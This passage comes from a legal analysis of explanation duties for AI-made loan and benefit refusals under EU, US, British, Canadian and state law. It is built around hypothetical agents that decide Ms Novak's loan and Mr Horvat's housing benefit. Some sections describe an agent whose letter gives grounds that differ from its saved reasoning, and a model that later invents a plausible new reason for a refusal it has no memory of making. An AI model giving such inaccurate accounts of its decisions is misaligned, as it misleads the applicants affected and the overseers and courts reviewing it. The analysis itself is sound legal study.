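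People can get more detail under Article 15(3) of the GDPR, which separately entitles them to a copy of their personal data. Richard de la Tour notes that this can mean extracts from documents, or whole documents, where people need them to exercise their rights. The bank can send Ms Novak these documents with a one-page explanation, but it cannot leave her to find the explanation in them.

The statements in both of the following letters are correct, but only the second letter would pass the CJEU's tests.

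| Part of the letter | Failing explanation | Passing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Your income does not leave enough after your existing commitments. | Our AI system judged your job to be insecure and counted only 90 per cent of your salary. On that basis, you would be 37 euros short each month. |
| Information used | We used your application, your credit file and other available information. | We used your application, your credit file, six months of bank statements and a fraud score of 41 out of 100. The system also relied on the attached news article about job cuts at a company it took to be your employer. |
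| Procedure | Our system considers many factors under our lending policy. | Our policy permits this deduction but does not require it. The system chose to make it, and no employee reviewed the decision. |
| What would have changed the result | You would have needed a net income of 2,608 euros a month. | With your full salary, you would have had 203 euros left. We require 150 and would have approved the loan. |
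| Next step | Please contact us if you have any questions. | If the article is not about your employer, or your job is secure, please tell us. An employee will then review the refusal. |

The second letter is short and leaves out most of the 14 steps, yet Ms Novak could answer it the same day. The bank may write that it "would have approved the loan" only if it has evidence, such as the result of re-running the agent without the article. The model's written reasoning also listed the late card payment and the fraud score as grounds. If Ms Novak later obtained that text, the bank would have to explain why it differs from the letter, much as D&B did.

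PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that on 19 November 2025 the Wiesbaden Administrative Court found SCHUFA's generic explanation of a score of 85.96 per cent inadequate. The court required SCHUFA to name the specific factors behind the score and their weighting. The data protection commissioner of Hesse had considered SCHUFA's answers sufficient, according to IHK Saarland, a German chamber of commerce.

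The CJEU's tests do not expressly mention weighting, though Richard de la Tour included it in point 76. An agent has no table of weights that a bank could disclose, so the nearest equivalent is to tell the applicant which facts decided the case and which made no difference.

A company may refuse some requests altogether. In the Brillen Rottler case, a man subscribed to an optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. The CJEU ruled that a company can refuse a request as abusive if the person makes it only to claim compensation afterwards (*A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered*, 2026). This would not let the bank refuse Ms Novak's request, because she wants to know why she did not get a loan.

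### Trade secrets, prompts and other people's data

Austrian law had supported D&B's claim to secrecy because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. In paragraph 75, the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

Paragraphs 67 to 76 set out a procedure instead. A company that believes the explanation contains a trade secret or another person's protected data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides whether the applicant may see all of it or only part. Paragraph 70 adds that these considerations should not lead to a refusal of all information. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it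 is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it.

Ms Novak's bank might want to protect its standing instructions to the agent (the system prompt). Often there is no conflict, because she needs to know the rule that reduced her income, not the exact wording of the prompt. The bank has a better case if the rule itself is sensitive, such as one about which payment patterns suggest fraud. But if such a rule decided the application, the bank can't silently leave it out of the letter and has to show the rule to the authority.

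The language model belongs to an outside vendor, which will also want to protect it. Richard de la Tour expects few disputes of this kind. He thinks the right does not extend to algorithms or other technical information that a layperson could not understand, so an explanation will seldom reveal them. The same reasoning covers the billions of numbers that make up the model, but not the model's written reasoning, which is ordinary prose about Ms Novak. The vendor may hold that text in encrypted form, and the bank cannot submit a text that it does not have. However, Article 58 of the GDPR allows an authority to demand information from a processor as well as from the controller, so it could ask the vendor directly, provided that the vendor still has the text.

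The trace contains other people's data too. Ms Novak's bank statements name her landlord and anyone who has sent her money, and the article may name employees who lost their jobs. She has already seen the statements and the article is public, so the bank would have little reason to withhold either. A list of other applicants the fraud-scoring agent compared her with would be more sensitive.

Richard de la Tour thought that anonymised cases could help people understand a decision, though he did not accept the Vienna expert's idea of disclosing identifiable ones. For example, if the bank disclosed 25 anonymised applications from people in jobs like Ms Novak's, and the agent had made the optional deduction in only six, she would have a good argument that it had applied the policy inconsistently.

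As the Vienna court itself pointed out, the applicant cannot check or dispute protected details that only the authority sees. The procedure could also burden lenders. As the judgment is worded, a company must send the information to the authority as soon as it considers the information protected, even if nobody has complained. A bank that claimed secrecy in thousands of cases would have to send thousands of files, which gives it a strong incentive to write explanations that contain no secrets.

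### The role of the system and the main elements of the decision

Article 86 of the AI Act, by contrast, will require the deployer, once the article takes effect, to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's "role" in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The Act doesn't define "role" or "main elements".

Hospes and colleagues take "role" to mean what people and machines each contribute to the decision. The deployer should say at which stage and for what purpose it used the system, how much of the decision the system determined, how far people could correct it, and how they used that power in the particular case. If a clerk had decided on Ms Novak's loan, the bank would have to say that the agent gathered the evidence and recommended a refusal, and that the clerk could have overruled it but agreed.

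When the agent did everything, the statement could simply be that no person took part. Ms Novak would still learn from this that the decision was solely automated and that she can demand human intervention under the GDPR. But it would be incomplete, because the agent decided to search for her employer, accepted the article as accurate, chose the deduction, calculated the result and wrote the letter, and she might object to any of these. Describing the separate tasks matters even more when a clerk makes the final decision, because a clerk who sees only the evidence the agent chose to collect depends on the agent, even if she weighs that evidence freely.

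Hospes and colleagues suggest that the main elements should include the factors behind the decision and how they contributed to it, the consequences for the person, and a rough description of how the system works. They also recommend naming a contact for human review, and suggest that the requirements for an explanation should rise with the seriousness of the harm. Because Article 86 sets no deadline, they would apply the GDPR's limit of one month, with two more for complex requests.

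Scholars disagree about whether Article 86 requires a deployer to say which inputs influenced the result most. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks it generally does not, except where those inputs belong to the main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues include them in the explanation because their weighting can reveal discrimination. The drafting history provides another argument for a narrow reading. The European Parliament's version called for the "main parameters" of the decision and "the related input data", but the final text mentions only "main elements". A bank could infer that it does not have to disclose the inputs.

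Hospes and colleagues reply that recital 171 requires an explanation that enables people to exercise their rights, which they can hardly do without knowing what the decision was based on. They add that the GDPR's right of access does not cover every input, since inputs need not be personal data. Ms Novak's case supports both points. The decisive input was a news article about a company she had never worked for, and an explanation that left it out would be useless to her.

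BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, calls for still fuller explanations, covering the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs, and how the deployer used them and reached the outcome. Explanations should also enable people to recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority. BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines under which deployers would explain decisions without being asked and would have to give reasons for any refusal to explain.

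BEUC's list of inputs follows fairly naturally from the purpose of Article 86. Its wish to expose faulty data and validation is harder to reconcile with the article's wording, because records of how the provider tested the agent are not elements of the decision on Ms Novak's loan. Including them would also lengthen her letter without giving her more of what the article requires. An authority can examine such records after a complaint. Oversight is different, because she would already learn from a truthful statement of the agent's role that nobody had reviewed the refusal.

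According to Hospes and colleagues, businesses object that explanations may expose trade secrets to competitors or conflict with copyright and patents, and that machine learning results are technically difficult to explain. On secrecy, the researchers think the CJEU's ban on refusing all information probably applies to Article 86 as well. On the technical objection, they reply that the law does not require a full account of every parameter. They underestimate the difficulty with agents. The bank may be unable to tell which of 14 steps decided the case, and it still has to find out even if it is allowed to write only a short letter.

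### Whether both rights apply at once

Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply where a person can get an explanation under the GDPR. Hospes and colleagues believe that the two rights can coexist because their conditions and content differ. The GDPR, for example, does not expressly require a company to explain the role of the system.

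The drafting history also counts against the reading by Hospes and colleagues. Parliament's version stated that the right applied regardless of the GDPR's provisions on information and automated decisions, and the final text replaced that sentence with the present restriction. They acknowledge this but give little weight to a superseded draft. The phrase "to the extent" does support their reading, because it suggests comparing the two rights piece by piece and letting Article 86 supply whatever the GDPR leaves out.

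Ms Novak would need little further explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already entitles her to an explanation of how the mechanism worked, and an honest one would almost certainly mention that an agent did all the work. The dispute therefore makes little practical difference when a refusal is solely automated. A bank can avoid the dispute by adding a sentence on the agent's role to the letter it owes under the GDPR.

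### The Bulgarian references

The Sofia District Court has asked the CJEU to interpret Article 86. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that its automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86. The court referred 17 questions in November 2024, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). The boldest is whether a judge may demand the source code, the algorithm and the "black box data" from the company.

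The CJEU does not appear to have answered any of them. In July 2025, the Sofia court made a second reference in a case between the same parties. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the CJEU rejected it that December as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not adequately explained why it needed an answer or how the EU rules related to Bulgarian law. The dispute was not a promising test of Article 86 anyway, because Annex III does not list calculating phone bills as a high-risk use.

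A third reference bears more directly on the conflict between completeness and brevity. EU Law Radar, a website that follows CJEU cases, lists it as pending in its analysis *Case C-245/25, DZI*. In a dispute between two insurers, an expert wrote a report using software that he had not developed and could not fully explain. The Sofia court asks whether Article 86 requires "a full account of the algorithm for all the calculations and assumptions made". EU Law Radar warns that if it does, proprietary software would be practically unusable in court, and that if it does not, how much anyone can explain would depend on the software licence. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests a middle course, in which the expert explains the method and the decisive assumptions without disclosing the code. But that judgment concerned what a layperson needs to contest a decision, and a court that bases its own ruling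 on the software's output may need to know considerably more.

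## Giving the reasons for a refused loan

The CJEU had to derive its tests from a few general words in the GDPR, but American lenders have worked under more detailed rules since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must provide them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties for lenders that rely on credit reports or other outside information.

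If an American bank had used the same agent to refuse the same application, it would have had to give Ms Novak an adverse action notice. US lenders must give this notice, with specific reasons, when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. The duty applies whether a clerk or software refuses the loan, so it would not matter whether the decision was solely automated.

### What the notice must contain

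The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, explains the notice rules in its official *Comment for 1002.9*. The bank has 30 days to notify Ms Novak once it has all the information it normally considers. It can give its reasons in the notice or tell her that she may ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so and the bank then has 30 days to answer, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

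These deadlines also apply if a request for bank statements fails and the agent closes the application, so the bank can't stay silent. It may refuse the application as incomplete, but only if Ms Novak could supply the missing information and the bank has too little data to decide without it. Otherwise it must decide using the information it has and give the real reasons.

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal policies or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the commentary, the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This test is close to the CJEU's "actually applied", and a plausible reason that played no part in the decision fails both.

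The American notice can be less detailed in other respects. The bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against Ms Novak, so it can write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. The regulation does not specify how many reasons the bank must give, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

If a bank refuses a loan based even partly on a credit bureau's report, the FCRA requires it to identify the bureau and explain that the bureau did not make the decision. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* adds that the applicant can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute errors in it. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the bank must state the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent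 credit inquiries.

These key factors explain the score, but the score may not be the reason for the refusal. A bureau might report that a short credit history lowered Ms Novak's score, while the bank found the score acceptable and refused her for another reason. Under the commentary, disclosing the key factors therefore does not satisfy the ECOA.

A separate FCRA duty covers information from third parties that are not credit bureaus. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, it applies when a lender refuses credit or charges more because of such information about matters such as the person's creditworthiness, character or way of life. The lender must tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask in writing about the information. If she does, the lender must disclose the nature of the information.

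### A notice for Ms Novak

A notice that meets these requirements could read as follows.

| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | We have declined your application for a loan of 12,000 dollars over 48 months. |
| Principal reason | We considered your employment insecure because of a news report about job cuts at a company our system took to be your employer. We therefore counted only 90 per cent of your salary, which left too little to cover the loan. |
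| Credit report | We relied in part on a report from the credit bureau named below. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors with the bureau. |
| Other outside information | We also relied on information from a source that is not a credit bureau. You can write to us within 60 days to ask about the nature of this information. |
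| Legal details | The bank's name and address, the ECOA's anti-discrimination statement, and the name and address of the federal agency that supervises the bank. |

The bank could leave out the sentence about the deduction, since it does not have to explain how a factor worked. Including it adds one line and shows Ms Novak that her actual salary was not the problem.

The late card payment is not among the stated reasons because it did not affect the result. The older loan was not a principal reason either, because without its instalment of 160 dollars she would still have had only 123 dollars left on the reduced income, below the required 150. But the agent did subtract the instalment, which it found in the credit file, so the refusal relied partly on a credit report. The bank must therefore give her the FCRA disclosure, even though nothing in that report decided the case.

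### A reason from a web search

A traditional scoring model can only give reasons from a list that the lender drew up beforehand. The agent found the decisive news article by itself at step 7. Bank staff may never have thought of a news article as a reason to refuse a loan, and software that picks reasons from a fixed list of codes would have no code for it.

The search also leaves Ms Novak with weaker rights. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that when a lender refuses an applicant after reviewing her rental history, her rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. The same is true of employment records. If a screening company had sold the bank a report on Ms Novak that mentioned the job cuts, she could get a free copy and dispute it, and the company would have to investigate. When the agent finds the article on its own, she can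 ask about the nature of the information, but no outside company has to check it.

The bank could not easily avoid this weaker duty by arguing that the article is about a company and never mentions Ms Novak. The agent used the article only to judge whether she could repay, and the commentary describes the FCRA duty as covering information from any source other than the applicant or the lender's own files. A bank that gives its agent access to the web should include the disclosure whenever a search result contributed to a refusal.

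### Findings that count only together

Suppose the agent refused another applicant, Mr Reyes, because of a late card payment, a middling fraud score and a tight budget, and would have approved his loan if any one of the three had been absent.

The bank could list all three as principal reasons. Each is accurate and three is below the advised maximum, so the notice would probably comply. But Mr Reyes would think he had to correct all three faults, when correcting any one would have been enough. The commentary permits this because it doesn't require lenders to explain how factors interact.

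The more findings a refusal rests on, the harder it is to explain in a short list. An agent might refuse someone because of seven small doubts, none of which would matter without the others. If the bank names the four that sound most serious, it leaves out three that were just as necessary. The commentary on Regulation B only advises keeping to four reasons, while the duty to disclose the principal reasons is binding, so a lender should not use the advice to justify an incomplete list. It could instead give the combination as one reason, such as "Several minor concerns that together exceeded our limit", and then list all seven. Regulation B allows a reason to have several parts, though listing seven goes against the commentary's assumption that short lists are more helpful.

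### The closest box on the form

Regulation B includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons. Two of them nearly fit Ms Novak, but both are wrong. One is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but her income was sufficient until the agent reduced it. The other is "Temporary or irregular employment", but her job is permanent.

Under the regulation, a lender does not comply by "checking the closest identifiable factor listed" if it is not the factor the lender actually used. This applies even when the difference is small. In the accompanying example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" and not the form's "insufficient credit references". A bank that refused a loan because of a news report would have to tick "Other" and describe the report.

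An agent can easily make this mistake. Its model was probably trained on many standard refusal letters, so it is likely to follow a calculation that ends in a shortfall with a familiar phrase about income. Ms Novak's original letter seems to contain such a phrase. Banks can also introduce the error by using software to match the agent's free-text reasons to the boxes on an old form.

### Different factors for each applicant

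For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways of selecting the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. If those applicants averaged 45 points for length of employment and Ms Novak received 20, her gap would be 25 points. If that were her largest gap, length of employment would be the first reason. The other method uses the average among all applicants.

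Both need every applicant to have points for the same factors. The agent looked up the news about Ms Novak's employer, but it may not do so for the next applicant, and it awards no points for what it finds. There is no average with which to compare her. (A later section covers ways of ranking an agent's factors by re-running the decision.)

Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically sound scoring system as a "judgmental system", a category written for loan officers. An agent that reads documents and applies a policy falls into this category almost automatically. The commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". In Ms Novak's case, no person made the decision, and the article was not in her record.

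A bank could hardly use that gap to avoid its duty, because the general rule on factors "actually considered" applies to the creditor, whatever system it uses. But what an agent "reviewed" is a poor guide to its reasons. The agent reviewed six months of bank statements and a useless website, but one article was decisive. The bank has to establish the principal reason in each case and can't rely on a table of reasons prepared in advance.

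When a system combines scoring and judgment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a "gray band" between passing and failing, and the lender refuses after a judgmental assessment, the reasons must come from both parts. If the 41 at step 8 had been a credit score in this band, the bank would have had to get the reasons behind it from the scoring agent's operator before the 30 days ran out, because the deciding agent received only the number.

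### The two circulars on complex algorithms

The Bureau dealt with AI directly in two circulars, both now withdrawn. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons whatever technology they use, even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify any. Under the circular, a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence, and a lender may not use an algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

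According to a footnote, after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret. By that standard, a bank could not have its agent explain the refusal and send Ms Novak the answer without validating it first.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers both the sample forms and data from outside the application and credit file. In an example much like the loan case, an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that the profession affects future income. In another example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type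 of shop or goods.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists them among dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden of compliance. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

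The withdrawal had limited effect because the circulars had never bound lenders, as the second one stated. They interpreted the ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary, which all remain in force. None of these makes an exception for complex software, so a bank that claims one would have to persuade a court to create it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for lawyers on using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

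Applicants have lost a set of examples that settled how specific a reason must be. An American bank could now write only "insecure employment" and argue that this is as specific as "length of residence", which the commentary accepts. The lost example about shopping habits supported requiring a more specific reason. Ms Novak's lawyer could still cite the regulation's distinction between bank references and credit references, and would have the stronger case, because the agent considered a report of job cuts and not the terms of her employment. But the outcome is less certain than it was before May 2025.

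### Who enforces the duty, and what changed in 2026

The Bureau also announced that it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require. It pointed out in its notice that other authorities share much of this work, including state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators. Applicants can also sue under the ECOA.

Consumer advocates doubt that banking regulators will fill the gap. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets has criticized new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group says the guidance ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

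The Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026 but left its rules on giving reasons unchanged. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the Bureau finalised three main changes on 22 April, with effect from 21 July. It removed the provisions that could make a lender liable for a practice that harms a protected group without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) describes a second rule, which changed the collection of data on small-business lending.

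The first of these changes makes the adverse action notice more important as evidence. Suppose the agent applied the optional deduction to 30 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of white applicants with similar jobs. Under the Bureau's new reading of the ECOA, this difference alone would not establish a violation, and an applicant would have to show that the lender treated her differently because of her race. She would at least learn from an accurate notice that the agent had made a deduction the policy left optional. If the notice instead attributed the refusal to her income, she would have no reason to look further.

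A court may strike down the new rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group had sued on 29 October in the federal court in Massachusetts to challenge all three changes.

That lawsuit is about the regulation, not any particular lender's AI. The 2023 circular's example of an enforcement case about unexpected reasons dates from 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission sued the card company CompuCredit. The Commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit limits because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. The case shows that lenders used surprising data long before language models existed. But CompuCredit had chosen to track those purchases, whereas Ms Novak's bank never told its agent to look for news about her employer.

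### What California and Colorado add

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares new rules in California and Colorado that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them by involving a person who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law also covers technology that only assists a decision, if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

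In California, a business must tell people before it uses such technology and must generally let them opt out or appeal to a person. If they ask, it must explain how the technology processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. In principle, Ms Novak could learn far more from this than from a federal notice.

California's rules will seldom help someone whom a bank has refused. They implement the state's privacy act, which exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That exemption covers most of what a bank collects to decide on a consumer loan, including the loan application and bank statements, so banks in California will have less to explain than landlords and employers. The privacy act also excludes publicly available information, such as a news article.

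Colorado's law matters more for lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's broader AI Act of 2024, which had never taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law's start. In November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the starting date as 1 January.

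A Colorado lender will have 30 days after an adverse decision to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. The applicant can then ask for the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, she can also request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) let lenders combine the plain-language description with the federal notice if a single document satisfied both laws.

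Ms Novak's notice would therefore need a few sentences about who or what made the decision, in addition to the reasons for refusal in the federal notice: "An AI system gathered the information, decided on your application and wrote this notice. No employee reviewed the decision. You can ask for the personal data the system used, have factual errors corrected and request a review by an employee."

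Zweifel-Keegan notes that the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so the bank could classify "insecure employment" as a prediction and leave it unchanged. But who employs her is a fact, and correcting it would remove the basis for the prediction. She can request that correction only if the bank tells her about the article, so her Colorado right to correction depends on an accurate federal notice.

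PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state's Department of Law had adopted its rules. They extend to decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked for at least twelve months to prepare. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the department had promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and that this promise would not bind it later.

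### The new European rule for consumer credit

The EU has also adopted a rule specifically for lending, Article 18 of Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit. It applies from 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal.

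Because the directive uses the word "involves", Ms Novak can demand an explanation even if a clerk studied the whole file and agreed with the agent, which she could not do under Article 22 of the GDPR. She can also use the directive a year before she can use Article 86 of the AI Act.

Article 18 also restricts what the agent may consider. The lender must use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances and verify it appropriately. It may not use information from social networks or sensitive data, such as a clinic's bill among the bank statements. The directive does not ban news articles, but an article about the wrong company is neither relevant nor accurate. Ms Novak could therefore object to the bank's use of the article as well as to the agent's conclusion.

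A directive takes effect through national law, and the member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the laws needed for this one. France did so with an ordinance in September 2025, which applies from the common starting date. If Ms Novak's country is late, she generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank. A national court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and she would keep her rights under the GDPR. But if a clerk made the decision, she could be left without an explanation or a review until her parliament acts.

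## Giving reasons for a public authority's decision

A private bank can refuse a loan for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory, even a foolish one, as long as it tells the applicant what the reason was. A public authority has less freedom because it has only the powers the law gives it. If a statute grants a benefit to everyone who meets certain conditions, an official can't refuse an eligible applicant because the application looks risky. The authority's reasons must therefore justify the refusal legally by connecting the facts it found to a rule that permits it.

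The reasons a public authority gives must be the ones it had when it decided. A justification that a lawyer thinks of later is of little use, however good it is.

### Where the duty comes from

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of a general right to good administration. The article binds only EU institutions, but the EU's Court of Justice also treats the duty as a general principle, which national authorities must respect when they apply EU law. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the court held that the person must in principle receive the reasons together with the decision. An institution that gave no reasons with its decision cannot correct this by giving them in court.

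In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions by federal agencies. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was being reorganised. It relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the Commission's order and would not uphold it on other grounds. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for its own reasons, and won in 1947. A person who wins a case about reasons may therefore get a new decision that is no better than the old one.

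*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) describes what the reasons must contain. A federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, without considering whether to require airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection" between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Court disregarded the justifications the agency's lawyers offered later.

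British law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts often require reasons as a matter of fairness. The usual standard comes from *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004). A planning inspector had allowed a Gypsy woman in poor health to keep her mobile home on protected land, and the council argued that his reasons were inadequate. The House of Lords found them adequate. Reasons can be brief, but the reader must be able to understand the result and the conclusions on the main disputed points. They must not leave substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker misunderstood the law. A challenger also has to show that the poor reasons caused real prejudice.

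Canada's leading case is *Vavilov* (2019), in which an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable. It held that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must justify the result in those reasons, and a justifiable result alone is not enough. The reasons must also reflect how seriously the decision affects the person's life. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) requires federal departments to give a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached an automated decision. At the higher of the directive's four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

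### A refused housing benefit

The timing rule causes particular trouble when a language model can produce a new explanation at any time. Suppose Mr Horvat applies to his city for housing benefit. People who live alone qualify if their net income is no more than 1,500 euros a month, and a partner's income counts if the couple live together. Mr Horvat earns 1,380 euros. The city's agent reads his bank statements and finds that a Ms Lang pays him 300 euros every month. It then requests his electricity readings, which are high for one person. It concludes that Ms Lang is his partner and lives with him, and refuses the benefit. Ms Lang is in fact his sister, who lives in another town and is repaying a loan.

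Mr Horvat appeals, and an official has to defend the refusal. After she gives the file to the model and asks why it refused, the city has three texts.

| Date | Text | Ground for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Written reasoning saved during the decision | Ms Lang lives with the applicant, so her income counts |
| 3 March | Letter to Mr Horvat | "Your household income is above the limit." |
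| 14 April | The model's answer to the official | The applicant failed to declare 300 euros a month of his own income |

When the model wrote its answer of 14 April, it had no memory of what it did on 3 March. It used the file to write a plausible ground for refusing, as a lawyer new to the case might. That ground agrees with the letter, since adding 300 euros to 1,380 gives 1,680, which is above the limit. If the official had also given the model the complete trace, its answer would probably have been better, but the model would still have been inferring the reasons afterwards from the record.

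An American court would ask whether the answer expands on the original reason or replaces it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an agency may later elaborate on the reason it gave, but must make a new decision to rely on a new reason. The city would call the undeclared 300 euros an elaboration, since the letter mentioned income. The saved reasoning shows that it is a new reason, because the agent had counted Ms Lang's income and never treated her payments as Mr Horvat's income. If the city had kept only the letter, the substitution would have been very hard to detect.

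Similarly, English courts let a public authority clarify its reasons in court but don't normally let it replace them. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council refused housing to a family, saying it didn't believe that relatives had harassed them in Greece. Once the case was in court, an officer said he had refused because the family could reasonably have stayed there even if their story was true. The Court of Appeal did not accept the new reason.

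German law is more lenient and lets an authority supply a missing statement of reasons even during court proceedings. An official would still have to state the city's reasons truthfully, and the model's answer of 14 April is poor evidence of what those reasons were.

A simple solution is for the official to reopen the case, ask Mr Horvat about the payments and make a new decision with her own reasons. The model's answer may help her by drawing her attention to the 300 euros, but she can't present it as the reason for the March decision.

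### Whether saved reasoning counts

The reasoning saved on 3 March isn't open to the same objection, because it existed when the city refused the benefit. It may not contain the city's reasons, though, because no official read or approved it and Mr Horvat received only a letter. A court could use the saved reasoning to make sense of a brief letter, because *Vavilov* allows judges to read reasons together with the record. But Mr Horvat has still had no chance to answer a claim about his sister, because nobody showed it to him.

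An authority could decide in advance that the AI agent's written reasoning, or a summary made at the time, forms part of every decision, and send it with the decision letter. It would then have to defend everything in that text. Some authorities may prefer to treat the text as internal deliberation, which American agencies usually leave out of the record they give a court. An agency that does this would find it hard to rely on the same text later as its official reasons.

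A conflict between the saved text and the letter also puts the authority at risk. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. A letter that gives grounds the model did not use misleads the recipient, even if there was no intent to deceive.

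Even if the city adopts the saved reasoning, the text may not be faithful, which a later section examines. Even if it is faithful, the reasoning may be legally flawed. Regular payments and a high electricity bill are weak evidence that two people live as a couple, so a court applying *State Farm* might well find no rational connection between these facts and the refusal, in which case the saved text would help Mr Horvat more than the city.

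### Court rulings on opaque systems

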